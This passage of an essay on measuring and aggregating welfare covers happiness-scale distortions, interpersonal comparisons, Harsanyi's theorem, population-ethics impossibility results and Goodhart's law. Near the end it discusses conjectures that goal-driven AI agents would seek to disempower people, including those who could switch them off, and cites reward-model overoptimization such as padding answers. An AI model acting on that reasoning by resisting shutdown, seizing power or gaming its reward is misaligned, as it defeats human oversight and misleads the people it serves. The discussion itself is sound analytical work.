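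Economists usually deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that the assumption only helps if the two curves have exactly the same spread. Say happiness has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in Ashby, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in Barton, so that Ashby is ahead. Now replace each person's happiness *h* with e to the power *h*, which stretches the top of the scale. The mean of such a quantity is e to the power of the old mean plus half the variance. Ashby's new mean is about 4.5 and Barton's about 6.9. Everyone is still in the same order and still gives the same answer to the survey. (If the more spread-out group starts ahead, stretching the bottom of the scale does the same job.)

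Bond and Lang reversed results in nine areas of happiness research this way, using transformations they considered plausible. The empirical companion to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* covers some famous examples, including the U-shaped relation between happiness and age, the effects of marriage, children and disability, and the Easterlin paradox (the finding that countries do not seem to get happier as they get richer). Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups turn feelings into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected that assumption.

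One solution is to compare medians, because stretching the scale does not change their order. The median resident is "pretty happy" in Ashby and "not too happy" in Barton under either scoring. A utilitarian cannot use this solution, though, because total welfare depends on the mean.

### How people actually use the scale

Bond and Lang showed that a reversal is possible, but not how strangely people would have to use the scale to produce it. To investigate this, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, built an index of how uneven the steps on a scale are. The index is the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by its largest possible value, so 0 means that all the steps are equal and 1 means that a single step covers the whole range.

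In an April 2026 survey, 549 people in the UK and 578 in the US rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then dragged sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed. The sliders started in random positions so that nobody could leave them evenly spaced by default. Among the 883 people who passed attention and comprehension checks, the average unevenness score was 0.174, after a correction for people who had not moved the sliders far enough. About 36 per cent said they had meant the steps to be equal, roughly another third scored below 0.2, and very few scored above 0.5.

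People may not be able to draw their own mental scale accurately on request, but other methods gave similar figures. In one, researchers told a random subset of respondents to treat the scale as having equal steps and compared their answers with everyone else's, which gave 0.119. In another, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and later reported it in feet and inches, which gave about 0.14. The same exercise with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another.

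Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-ran the analyses in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contain more than 28,000 estimates. Some stretching of the scale could flip the sign of about 60 per cent of these estimates, so Bond and Lang were right that such reversals are possible. If the stretching is no more uneven than in the survey averages, it could flip about 25 per cent. Stretching within that limit could flip almost none of the estimates that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level and that the papers' own conclusions rest on. Uneven steps therefore give little reason to doubt a paper that reports, with good evidence, that unemployment makes people less satisfied.

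The relative sizes of effects, which cost-benefit analysis needs, are much less secure. To put a price on unemployment, for instance, an analyst works out how much income would make up for it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025), the previous year's version of the paper, found that this rate of exchange could vary tenfold under plausible departures from equal steps. Its methods gave similar results for the overall amount of unevenness but different results for which steps are the large ones, so there is no agreed correction to apply.

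The health authority has the same problem. It compares two steps near the top of the scale with three lower down, so its choice depends entirely on the relative size of those steps. The depression service would match the clinic if the steps between 6 and 8 were about 16 per cent shorter than the average step and those between 2 and 5 about 9 per cent longer. On Kaiser and Lepinteur's index, that is an unevenness of about 0.03, much less than any of their methods found. The true distortion might run the other way and favour the clinic, but the clinic's 30 per cent lead depends on the steps being much more even than anyone has found them to be.

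All of this assumes that everyone reads the scale the same way. Fabian et al. (2024), who study how people interpret life-satisfaction questions, think differences between respondents could cause much more trouble for statistical analysis than uneven steps. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured these differences with calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everybody. They asked 3,358 American online workers to rate, from 0 to 100, things like how dark a grey circle was, how curvy a line was, or how good a memory the person in a short description had. Each worker answered 18 of these questions alongside questions about their own life.

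People differed in two main ways: some gave higher numbers across the board, a difference Benjamin and colleagues call a shifter, and some spread their answers over more of the scale, which they call a stretcher. A shifter does not affect a sum of gains, because someone who adds ten points to every answer still reports the same improvement, but a stretcher changes the size of the reported gain. If depressed patients squeeze their answers into two-thirds of the range that pain patients use, each of their points is worth one and a half of the pain patients' points. This is the *k* of 1.5 that put the depression service ahead. Nearly 90 per cent of the variation in stretchers persisted when people answered again about seven weeks later, so it is not just carelessness.

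Adjusting for these habits barely changed the relation between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age or income, but it did change several results for anxiety. People's lives also looked more equal, because the variance of reported wellbeing fell by more than half once Benjamin and colleagues removed differences in scale use and random error. The weak point is the assumption that people use the scale for their own lives as they do for circles. Their average ratings of the visual questions and of their own wellbeing had a correlation of only 0.12. The correlation was 0.39 for the written descriptions, but some of that may arise because respondents fill in missing details from their own situation.

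*A Happy Probability* (2024) reviews the evidence on whether the steps on a wellbeing scale are equal and whether different people's scores are comparable. It concludes that any departures from these assumptions are small enough that few practical conclusions would need to change. Later work mostly supports this for questions about direction, such as whether unemployment is bad for people, but the conclusion is too optimistic for comparisons between two different kinds of gain that are close in value.

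### Whether anyone can compare two minds

Calibration questions can correct for differences in how people use numbers, but not for differences in how intensely they feel. The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, and that nobody would ever find out if it were more sensitive to everything in the same proportion (quoted in Coakley 2015, *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*). The more sensitive person would make the same choices as anyone else, and would presumably give the same survey answers.

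In the 1930s Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, argued that economists had no scientific basis for comparing different people's satisfaction. He was criticising a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so moving it from rich to poor raises total welfare. Robbins accepted that choices reveal how one person ranks two goods. But if two people disagree about which of them would get more out of £100, he argued, no observation can settle it, because neither can look into the other's mind. "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people", he wrote. In 1938 he retold the story of a Brahmin who, when an official explained Bentham's system to him, objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin and was willing to treat people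 as equally capable of satisfaction, but he thought this was a moral assumption that no experiment supported.

People make these comparisons all the time. A nurse with one dose of morphine gives it to the patient with a crushed leg rather than the one with a sprained wrist. She judges by their injuries, their faces and what they tell her, and by the fact that human bodies work in much the same way. Robbins denied only that such judgments are scientific. But if science requires looking directly into another mind, it cannot establish that other people feel anything at all, and few economists want to be that strict. By ordinary standards of evidence, the nurse knows who is in more pain, but she cannot tell whether one patient's pain is 1.3 times another's. The health authority's choice depended on a ratio of about that size.

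Coakley, a philosopher, argues that the problem is entirely one of forming justified beliefs from incomplete evidence. In one example, ten students each cut a piece of red string and a piece of blue string. Seven report that their red piece is longer, and three that their blue piece is. Nobody has measured the pieces, but it is reasonable to believe that the red string is longer in total. One student might have cut more string than all the others combined, but there is no reason to believe this of any particular student. Coakley thinks people can form justified beliefs about total welfare in the same way, even if they know only how each person ranks the options. More detailed evidence makes those beliefs more secure.

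This argument depends mostly on a principle Coakley calls Unbiasedness, that everyone's information should get equal weight unless there is a reason to do otherwise. He offers two defences of it. It may be good scientific method not to assume hidden differences, or it may follow from treating people as moral equals. Relying on the moral defence concedes much of Robbins's point, since he had always said that the assumption of equality came from ethics. The methodological defence is more useful against him, but it is weaker wherever there is a positive reason to expect a difference. Depression may well be such a case, since it affects both how people feel and how they describe it.

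Ruling out comparisons of welfare between people severely limits how a society can rank its options, as Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Arrow held that comparing people's utilities "has no meaning", so he asked whether a social ranking could be built from individual rankings alone. Suppose three people rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle. The natural way to break the cycle is to ask who has most at stake, but that requires a comparison between people. Arrow's theorem extends the problem beyond majority voting. With at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and avoiding a dictator whose strict preferences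 always prevail. The problem remains if each person's utility is measured on a separate cardinal scale whose units cannot be compared with anyone else's. Comparable units would allow a society to rank options consistently by adding up utilities.

Coakley would drop the requirement to look at one pair at a time. If someone ranks A at the top of a list of seven and B at the bottom, that is some evidence of a large gap between them, which it seems perverse to ignore. This argument is convincing for an investigator trying to estimate welfare, but dropping the requirement is less attractive for a voting rule, because people could then change the result by adding options that nobody wants or by lying about where they rank them.

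### Harsanyi's route to the sum

Bentham told legislators to add up people's welfare, but he gave no argument for adding rather than, say, giving extra weight to the worst off. John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist, supplied one in 1955. Greaves states his theorem for a fixed group of people and for gambles over what might happen to them. It has three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person satisfies the assumptions of expected utility theory, the theory behind Ruth's number.
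2. The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies them too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

It follows that overall goodness is a sum of individual utilities, one for each person, with suitably chosen units. Suppose, for example, that Ann and Ben could get utilities of 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, or 0.45 each. A planner who strongly favours equality thinks the two unequal outcomes are equally good, and both worse than 0.45 each. A coin toss between the unequal outcomes gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of 0.5 each, more than 0.45, so by premise 3 the toss is better overall. But by premise 2, a toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them, so the toss is also worse than 0.45 each, a contradiction. To satisfy all the premises,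 the planner must rank the outcomes by their sums, which are 1, 1 and 0.9.

Harsanyi gave a second argument, in which an impartial observer ranks societies as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them. It leads to the same kind of sum.

An egalitarian can reject premise 2 or premise 3. Premise 2 implies that giving the good outcome to Ann is just as good as tossing a coin to decide whether she or Ben gets it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. Others reject premise 3, arguing that a gamble which is better for each person beforehand need not be better overall if it is certain to leave one of them badly off.

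The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a different objection. Even if every premise is true, Harsanyi has shown only that overall goodness is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, while utilitarians need it to be a sum of welfare. Suppose everyone is like the cautious version of Ruth, with a utility equal to the square root of their welfare. We can raise either Ann's welfare from 0 to 0.25 or Ben's from 0.25 to 0.64. Ben would gain more welfare (0.39 against 0.25), but Ann would gain more utility (0.5 against 0.3), so Harsanyi's sum favours Ann. In terms of welfare, this is prioritarianism, which the theorem cannot rule out.

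Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, answers that the objection depends on a fact that probably does not exist. She compares it to asking whether one cubic package is "twice as big" as another. Everybody agrees which cube is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, surface or volume, and ordinary usage does not determine which. She thinks the word "well-being" was similarly vague before the 1940s. People had a fair idea of which lives were better for those who lived them, but their usage did not determine exactly how much better. So there was no definite quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. He gave a vague word a precise meaning, and on that meaning his premises do lead to a sum.

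Greaves presents this conclusion as tentative, and it does rest on there being few alternatives. Besides Edgeworth-style counting of steps, she considers measuring whatever physical process underlies happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. As with Edgeworth's steps, equal differences in firing rate may not be equally important. The utility scale is at least tied to how much outcomes matter, since it comes from judgments about which gambles are better for a person. A critic can still say that the cautious Ruth makes sense. Ruth seems to know how bad it is to be housebound and, separately, to dislike taking chances, but Harsanyi's definition leaves no room for a dislike of taking chances with welfare itself. Sen appealed to this sort of introspection. Greaves replies that introspection alone does not prove that a word has a definite meaning.

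She fully accepts another criticism, which matters more to the health authority. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, and the three premises don't determine how Ann's unit compares with Ben's. At most, then, Harsanyi established that overall goodness is a *weighted* sum of people's welfare, with weights that have to come from somewhere else. The authority's *k* is one of these weights, so the theorem supports adding up welfare but doesn't determine the value of *k*.

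### Rough comparisons and ranges

If welfare comparisons between people are meaningless, the authority can only recommend changes that make nobody worse off. Its two groups of patients want different things from one budget, so it could recommend nothing, but it would still have to choose. Hardly anyone consistently believes that such comparisons are meaningless. Sen's example was the emperor Nero, who supposedly played music while Rome burned. Someone who says the fire lowered total welfare has compared Nero's pleasure with the Romans' suffering without needing an exact rate of exchange between them.

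Sen turned this thought into a method in 1970. The analyst uses a range of reasonable exchange rates instead of a single one, and ranks one option above another only if it scores higher at every rate in the range. The clinic scores 1,400 and the depression service 1,080 × *k*. If a depressed patient's point is worth between 0.8 and 1.25 of a pain patient's, the service scores at most 1,350, so the clinic ranks higher. If the range is 0.5 to 2, the service scores between 540 and 2,160, so neither option ranks above the other. If the service had room for 1,500 patients rather than 400, it would score at least 2,025 and rank higher across the wider range.

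Nobody knows how wide the range should be. Benjamin and colleagues' stretchers give some idea of how much people differ in using numbers, and Kaiser and Lepinteur's index does the same for uneven steps, but neither measures differences in how intensely people feel. If Greaves is right, part of the range would remain even with perfect data, because "how much better" has no fully definite meaning. Large differences can still hold despite this uncertainty, as they did for the nurse. The authority's original 30 per cent probably does not, and a utilitarian on its board should treat the choice as open until better evidence narrows the range.

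## Can all values be put on one scale?

Suppose the health authority knew exactly how much welfare each patient would gain, in units that mean the same for everyone. It could then add up the gains correctly, but it would still need a reason to think that it should maximise the total, and that a single ranking of outcomes can account for the other things people care about, such as rights, fairness and how many people there should be.

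### Adding up different people's lives

John Rawls, an American political philosopher, argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons" because it treats a whole society as if it were one person. A woman who has a tooth pulled accepts an hour of pain for years of comfort, and she is better off overall. If one person bears the pain and another gets the comfort, the first person is worse off.

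Rawls was right that a benefit to one person does not compensate another, but most people accept some uncompensated losses. A lifeboat crew that can reach either one swimmer or a group of five will normally go to the five, and nothing compensates the one who drowns. Harsanyi's theorem also derives a sum from what is good for each person separately. Rawls's objection is stronger against unlimited trade-offs, in which a slight pleasure for enough people outweighs an hour of agony for one.

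Robert Nozick made a related objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more welfare from resources than anyone else. Suppose each apple gives an ordinary person 1 unit of welfare and the monster 100, however many it has already eaten. Sharing 1,000 apples equally among 999 people and the monster produces 1,099 units, while giving them all to the monster produces 100,000. A utilitarian should apparently give the monster every apple, even if everyone else starves.

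The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a life millions of times better than a very good human one. If he is right, our reaction to the monster is weak evidence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggested in 2021 that digital minds might one day turn resources into happiness much more efficiently than people do, so the case may become real. Changing the formula does not remove the problem. A rule that always favours the worst-off person would ignore Nozick's happy monster, but it would give every apple to a miserable one that gained almost nothing from each.

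### What it costs to build in rights and fairness

Many consequentialists reply that outcomes contain more than welfare. If a deliberate killing makes an outcome worse in addition to the death itself, the surgeon who kills one patient to save five may produce the worse outcome. Suppose the ranking treats a killing as an extra harm equal to ten deaths. Killing one to save five then does harm equal to eleven deaths and prevents five, so the surgeon should not do it. But the ranking still favours killing one to save twelve, and a higher penalty only raises the number of people who must be saved to justify the killing.

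An infinite penalty would remove the threshold. James Griffin called this kind of priority "trumping", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* quotes his definition, which is that any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. Trumping leads to absurd results when outcomes are uncertain. If avoiding wrongful punishment trumped everything else, the slightest chance of convicting an innocent person would be reason enough to close the courts.

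The ranking also counts everybody's violations. If a surgeon could stop five other surgeons from killing one patient each by killing one patient herself, the outcome with one killing ranks higher, but most people who believe in rights would still forbid her to kill. A consequentialist can avoid this by giving each agent a separate ranking, with that agent's own killings near the bottom. But then two officials may rank the same outcomes differently without either being mistaken, and the town no longer has one ranking to maximise.

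Equality raises a similar problem of weights. Suppose Ann's welfare is 10 and Ben's is 4, and a policy would reduce Ann's to 4 and leave Ben's unchanged. If equality has enough weight, the policy ranks above doing nothing, even though it benefits nobody. Prioritarians avoid this result because they care about how badly off Ben is rather than about the gap between him and Ann.

Someone could instead keep rights out of the ranking and use them to rule out certain acts. But many people who do this still compare the remaining acts by their outcomes, as Arrhenius (2022) points out in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*. To do that, they need a consistent ranking, and there are two well-known reasons to doubt that they can have one.

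### Desserts and careers

Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. No utility function can represent such a pair, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. According to *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, this rules out even a purely ordinal measure.

The main evidence that such pairs exist is the small-improvement argument. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) sets out the version developed by the philosopher Ruth Chang. A diner has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and cares only about which tastes better to her.

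1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream is better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, the pie with cream would be better than the sorbet.
5. So the pie is not better than the sorbet, not worse, and not equally good.

Premise 4 works like a pair of evenly balanced scales, which an extra gram on one side will tip. Premise 2 is a fact about this diner. The dispute is mostly about premises 1 and 3. A defender of complete rankings can say that one dessert is slightly better and the diner has failed to notice. Chang answers that the diner has tasted both and is the authority on her own taste, so she has nothing left to find out. This answer is fairly convincing for desserts, but less so for the cases that matter, such as choosing between becoming a lawyer and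 becoming a musician, because nobody can sample both careers in full.

Chang concludes that the desserts are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and she considers options on a par comparable. *The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) defends this with a chain of small steps. It starts with an artist who is clearly worse than Mozart and improves the artist slightly, over and over, until the comparison becomes hard. A tiny improvement surely can't turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so they must be comparable at every step. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) objects that this argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable". It resembles the old argument that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain is a heap.

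John Broome, an economist turned philosopher, thinks vagueness explains the hard cases. If we add cream to the pie, then ice cream, then caramel, it eventually becomes clearly better than the sorbet, though no particular spoonful makes the difference. In between, it is neither true nor false that the pie is better, just as it is neither true nor false that a borderline bald man is bald. Premises 1 and 3 would then be too strong, because they rule out the pie being better. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for a fourth relation. He thinks that if it is false that the sorbet is better, but not false that the pie is, that difference is enough to make the pie better. A zone of parity would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on this argument, and Chang replies that hard cases do not feel like borderline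 ones. We lose nothing by stipulating whether a borderline bald man counts as bald, but if someone stipulated which of two careers is better, the question would remain.

On both Broome's and Chang's readings, a single set of numbers is more precise than the values it represents. If Broome is right, each way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking, and someone doing a calculation can reasonably trust whatever those rankings agree on, as Sen did with exchange rates between people. All of those rankings misdescribe the hard cases, however, if Chang is right.

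Goodman takes Chang's side and applies the argument to AI. Machine-learning systems train on an objective function that reduces each result to one number, so Goodman concludes that they cannot resolve choices between options on a par. The main example is a hiring algorithm. One condition of fairness is that its scores are accurate probabilities for each sex, so that 70 per cent of the women given a 70 per cent chance of being qualified are qualified, and likewise for men. The other two conditions are that qualified men and qualified women get the same average score, and that unqualified men and unqualified women do too. In general no algorithm can satisfy all three. Goodman infers that the rival definitions of fairness are on a par, but that does not follow, because one of them can still be better than the rest for hiring. The argument is stronger against systems that always select one option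 than against AI in general, because engineers can build a system that flags some choices as hard and leaves them to a person.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Arguments for parity rely on disputed judgments about particular pairs. Population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, has produced proofs instead. These matter to a health authority too, because funding fertility treatment or contraception changes how many people will exist.

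Total utilitarianism leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984, that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. In an example from Sakamoto (2024), *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, ten people with a welfare of 10 have a total of 100, while 101 people with a welfare of 1 have a total of 101. Maximising the average avoids this but has an arguably worse implication. Adding 100 people with a welfare of 1 to the original ten lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1, whose life is not worth living, lowers it only to 9. Maximising the average therefore means adding the person at −1 rather than the 100 others, which Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion.

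Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that no formula escapes every such problem. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, states the conditions of the simplest one roughly as follows, each with other things equal:

- *Quality.* At least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. (This contradicts the Repugnant Conclusion.)
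- *Inequality Aversion.* Take any well-off group and any two lower levels of welfare. If enough other people live at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to live at the middle level.
- *Egalitarian Dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in a perfectly equal one has higher welfare than everyone in the other, the equal one is better.
- *Dominance Addition.* Adding people whose lives are worth living, while also making everybody else better off, does not make a population worse.

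Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* shows, in a much shortened proof, that the conflict needs only four worlds. The numbers here mostly follow an example in Huemer (2008), *In Defence of Repugnance*.

| World | People and their welfare |
| --- | --- |
| W | 1 million at 100 |
| X | The same million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 |
| Y | 100 million at 2 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 |

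Let W be a population of the kind that Quality guarantees. By Dominance Addition, X is not worse than W, since the original million gain a point and the newcomers have lives worth living. By Inequality Aversion, Y is at least as good as X. (If 99 million newcomers are too few for this, we can use a large enough number.) By Egalitarian Dominance, Z is better than Y. In a complete ranking, Z is therefore better than W. But by Quality, W is at least as good as Z, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

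### Leaving comparisons open

Eckersley, a computer scientist, asked what happens if the ranking can leave some comparisons between worlds open. Leaving just one neighbouring pair open does not work. If the ranking leaves W and Z open but meets the other three conditions, then Z is better than Y, Y is at least as good as X, and X is at least as good as W. Transitivity then makes Z better than W, so that pair is not open. The same reasoning applies to any other neighbouring pair in the circle. A partial ranking that never directly contradicts a condition must therefore leave at least two of the comparisons open.

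One way to do this is to refuse to compare W with any of the other three worlds, while still holding that Z is better than X. Late in his life, Parfit suggested something similar. According to *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision* (Arrhenius, 2016), Parfit thought that in many important cases we can compare populations of different sizes only imprecisely.

A ranking that leaves W and Z open still fails the four conditions, because Quality requires W to be at least as good as Z. Thomas points out that the contradiction remains even if Dominance Addition only rules out X being worse than W, which an open comparison would satisfy. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, had already proved a related theorem for five conditions that no ranking can satisfy, complete or incomplete, even if it also takes account of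 fairness and liberty. Eckersley's claim that uncertain objectives avoid the paradoxes is therefore too generous. Giving no answer may well be better than giving a wrong one, but it still doesn't satisfy the conditions.

Eckersley's other approach assigns probabilities to complete rankings. It suits someone who thinks one ranking is correct but doesn't know which. For example, three conditions can form a circle: B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. Three rankings each break only one of these conditions.

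| Ranking, best first | Condition it breaks | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C, B, A | A is better than C | 1/3 |
| A, C, B | B is better than A | 1/3 |
| B, A, C | C is better than B | 1/3 |

Every possible ranking breaks at least one of the three conditions, so their probabilities of failing must add up to at least 1. At least one condition must therefore have a probability of failing of 1/3 or more, and the table shows that it need not be higher. The same argument gives 1/*n* for a circle of *n* conditions, or 25 per cent for Arrhenius's four. High confidence in some conditions limits confidence in the rest, so someone who is 95 per cent sure of three of Arrhenius's conditions must give the fourth, Quality, at least an 85 per cent chance of being false.

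The bound is much less demanding for long circles. Thomas gives another route to the Repugnant Conclusion, using the principle that a large enough increase in numbers always makes up for a slight fall in everyone's welfare. Lowering welfare from 100 to 2 one point at a time takes 98 steps, and Egalitarian Dominance and Quality bring the circle to 100 comparisons. A person could be 99 per cent sure of each comparison and still be consistent. But the 98 steps all rest on the same principle, so this person would have to think it 98 per cent likely that the principle fails somewhere.

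Probabilities also do not guarantee sensible choices. In the table, B has a two-thirds chance of being better than A, C of being better than B, and A of being better than C, the same cycle that arose with majority voting. A system that always switched to the option more likely to be better would never settle on one. If it would also pay a little for each switch, somebody could take all its money by offering the same three options repeatedly. Huemer uses a money pump of this kind to argue against people who deny that "better than" is transitive.

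### Giving up a condition instead

Eckersley concludes that researchers should not give high-stakes AI systems a complete ranking as their goal, and applies the same warning to rigid bureaucracies. But Arrhenius's theorem shows only that every complete ranking violates at least one condition, so the case against complete rankings depends on how bad it is to violate the least convincing condition.

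Huemer would give up Quality and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Everyone has a self-interested reason to prefer X to W, because the original million are slightly happier and the other 99 million would rather have their lives than not. Z then has more total welfare than X, and it is equally distributed. He thinks we resist the conclusion because we imagine living in each world and prefer the one where our own life would be wonderful. He also thinks we can't really grasp large numbers, so we give little weight to the extra people in Z.

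These are good reasons to distrust a gut reaction to Z, but intuitions about large numbers also support Inequality Aversion. Dominance Addition is also open to doubt, because someone who thinks that adding barely worthwhile lives can make a world worse has no reason to expect that one extra point for the original million will always make up for it.

Huemer is less isolated than he used to be. In 2021, 29 economists and philosophers argued that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should not be the main aim of population ethics. Spears and Budolfson proved that any candidate ranking that satisfies one of two basic axioms implies some version of the Repugnant Conclusion, once we include people whom the choice does not affect. If they are right, we cannot use that conclusion to choose between those rankings.

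Sakamoto constructs a complete ranking that avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion but gives up a different condition, Dominance Addition. An outcome's score has two parts. The first rises with total welfare but can never pass a fixed ceiling. The second is a kind of average, the geometric mean, that falls to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below. In the four worlds, the ranking breaks Dominance Addition because the 99 million newcomers lower this average from 100 to about 1.

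Sakamoto himself calls the result unacceptable. In his example, a galactic utopia of trillions of happy people loses most of its value when one person with zero welfare joins it. If the ceiling on the first part is 1, the enlarged utopia scores at most 1, so it ranks below a world containing a single person with a welfare of 2. His proof that six axioms conflict also holds for incomplete rankings, so leaving some comparisons undecided would not satisfy all six either.

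Another option is to reject Inequality Aversion and hold that no number of small gains to the worst off can make up for the loss of a million excellent lives. But if we divide the distance between an excellent life and a poor one into steps as small as the pleasure of a gram of chocolate, then at some point losing one such step would have to matter more than any number of larger gains to people who are worse off.

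Giving up transitivity does not help much. If every world in the circle is worse than another world in it, no option is at least as good as all the others, so ordinary act consequentialism implies that every available act is wrong. Arrhenius's 2022 chapter also shows that similar paradoxes arise without transitivity.

Each of these choices has a serious drawback, and calling a conclusion "repugnant" does not settle which condition to drop. Eckersley declines to choose for reasons that are as much political as mathematical. He argues that people are so uncertain, and disagree so much, that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a powerful system.

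That is reasonable advice for software that allocates a hospital's budget among people who disagree. It matters less where the rival rankings lead to the same choice, and *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* raises the possibility that they do for climate policy. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, found that two leading views designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion behave almost like total utilitarianism, given plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well. A system that leaves some comparisons open must also have a way to proceed when it meets one. Eckersley lists options such as waiting, choosing at random or asking a person, and admits that none is ideal.

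### Two unproved conjectures

Eckersley ends with two unproven conjectures about powerful agents. Both concern the worry that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to disempower others, since they might get in its way. The first is that agents whose objectives are open-ended and free of uncertainty will try to do this in all or almost all cases. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives will try to do it only if the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

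In support, Eckersley observes that totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty. This is some evidence, but such movements also wanted power for other reasons. An agent could also be certain of an objective that includes other people's freedom. Eckersley treats such an objective as a finely tuned exception and is unsure whether anyone could define it properly.

The second conjecture looks weaker. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for nearly any goal, so an agent that does not know which goal is right may still want them. People who can switch the agent off threaten almost everything it might turn out to value, so the conjecture's exception could apply to the people it is supposed to protect.

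## What happens when a substitute measure is maximised

Suppose the health authority knows exactly what it wants to maximise. It still can't observe that quantity directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable substitute such as the patients' questionnaire scores. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare. The questionnaire scores may be a decent guide to how patients are doing while the authority only reads them. If it starts paying clinics according to their scores, the clinics have a reason to pick patients whose scores rise easily and to hand out the questionnaire when patients are having a good day.

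### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Central bankers had found statistical relations between the money supply and other economic quantities, and hoped to use them to steer the economy. Goodhart wrote that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit the familiar wording about measures that become targets to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it a year later in an article on the auditing of British universities.

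The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law in the 1970s after studying social programmes. He argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more its use will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. The claim about distortion goes further than Goodhart did. For example, teachers who drill pupils for a test make the scores less informative, and they may also teach worse.

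In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Three of them apply to a basketball team that picks players by height, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019).

- *Regressional.* The proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so choosing by the proxy partly selects for the difference between them. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player.
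- *Extremal.* A relation that holds in the normal range breaks down far outside it. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal.* The proxy and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a chatbot's answers. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative.
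- *Adversarial.* Somebody with other aims games the proxy. Players who want a place on the team lie about their height.

*Embedded Agency* treats the regressional kind as the easiest to deal with, because a statistician can correct for an imperfect correlation. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because nothing in the ordinary range shows where the relation will stop holding.

### Value capture

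In all four cases somebody still wants the original goal. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a process he calls value capture, in which the goal itself changes. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their thinking. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about the step count. A researcher who went into science out of curiosity starts choosing projects for the citations they will bring. People in this position may hit all their targets and feel successful, so value capture can be harder to notice than cheating. Nguyen also objects that an institution designs its metric for everybody, so the metric is unlikely to suit any one person's life.

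In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but thinks it is unclear what. Every proxy leaves something out, but people can still use one to make decisions when their real values are too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks the narrower question of when maximising a proxy makes things worse by the true standard. He studies this problem, called proxy failure, with a model from AI research.

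### Why the omitted features fall to their minimum

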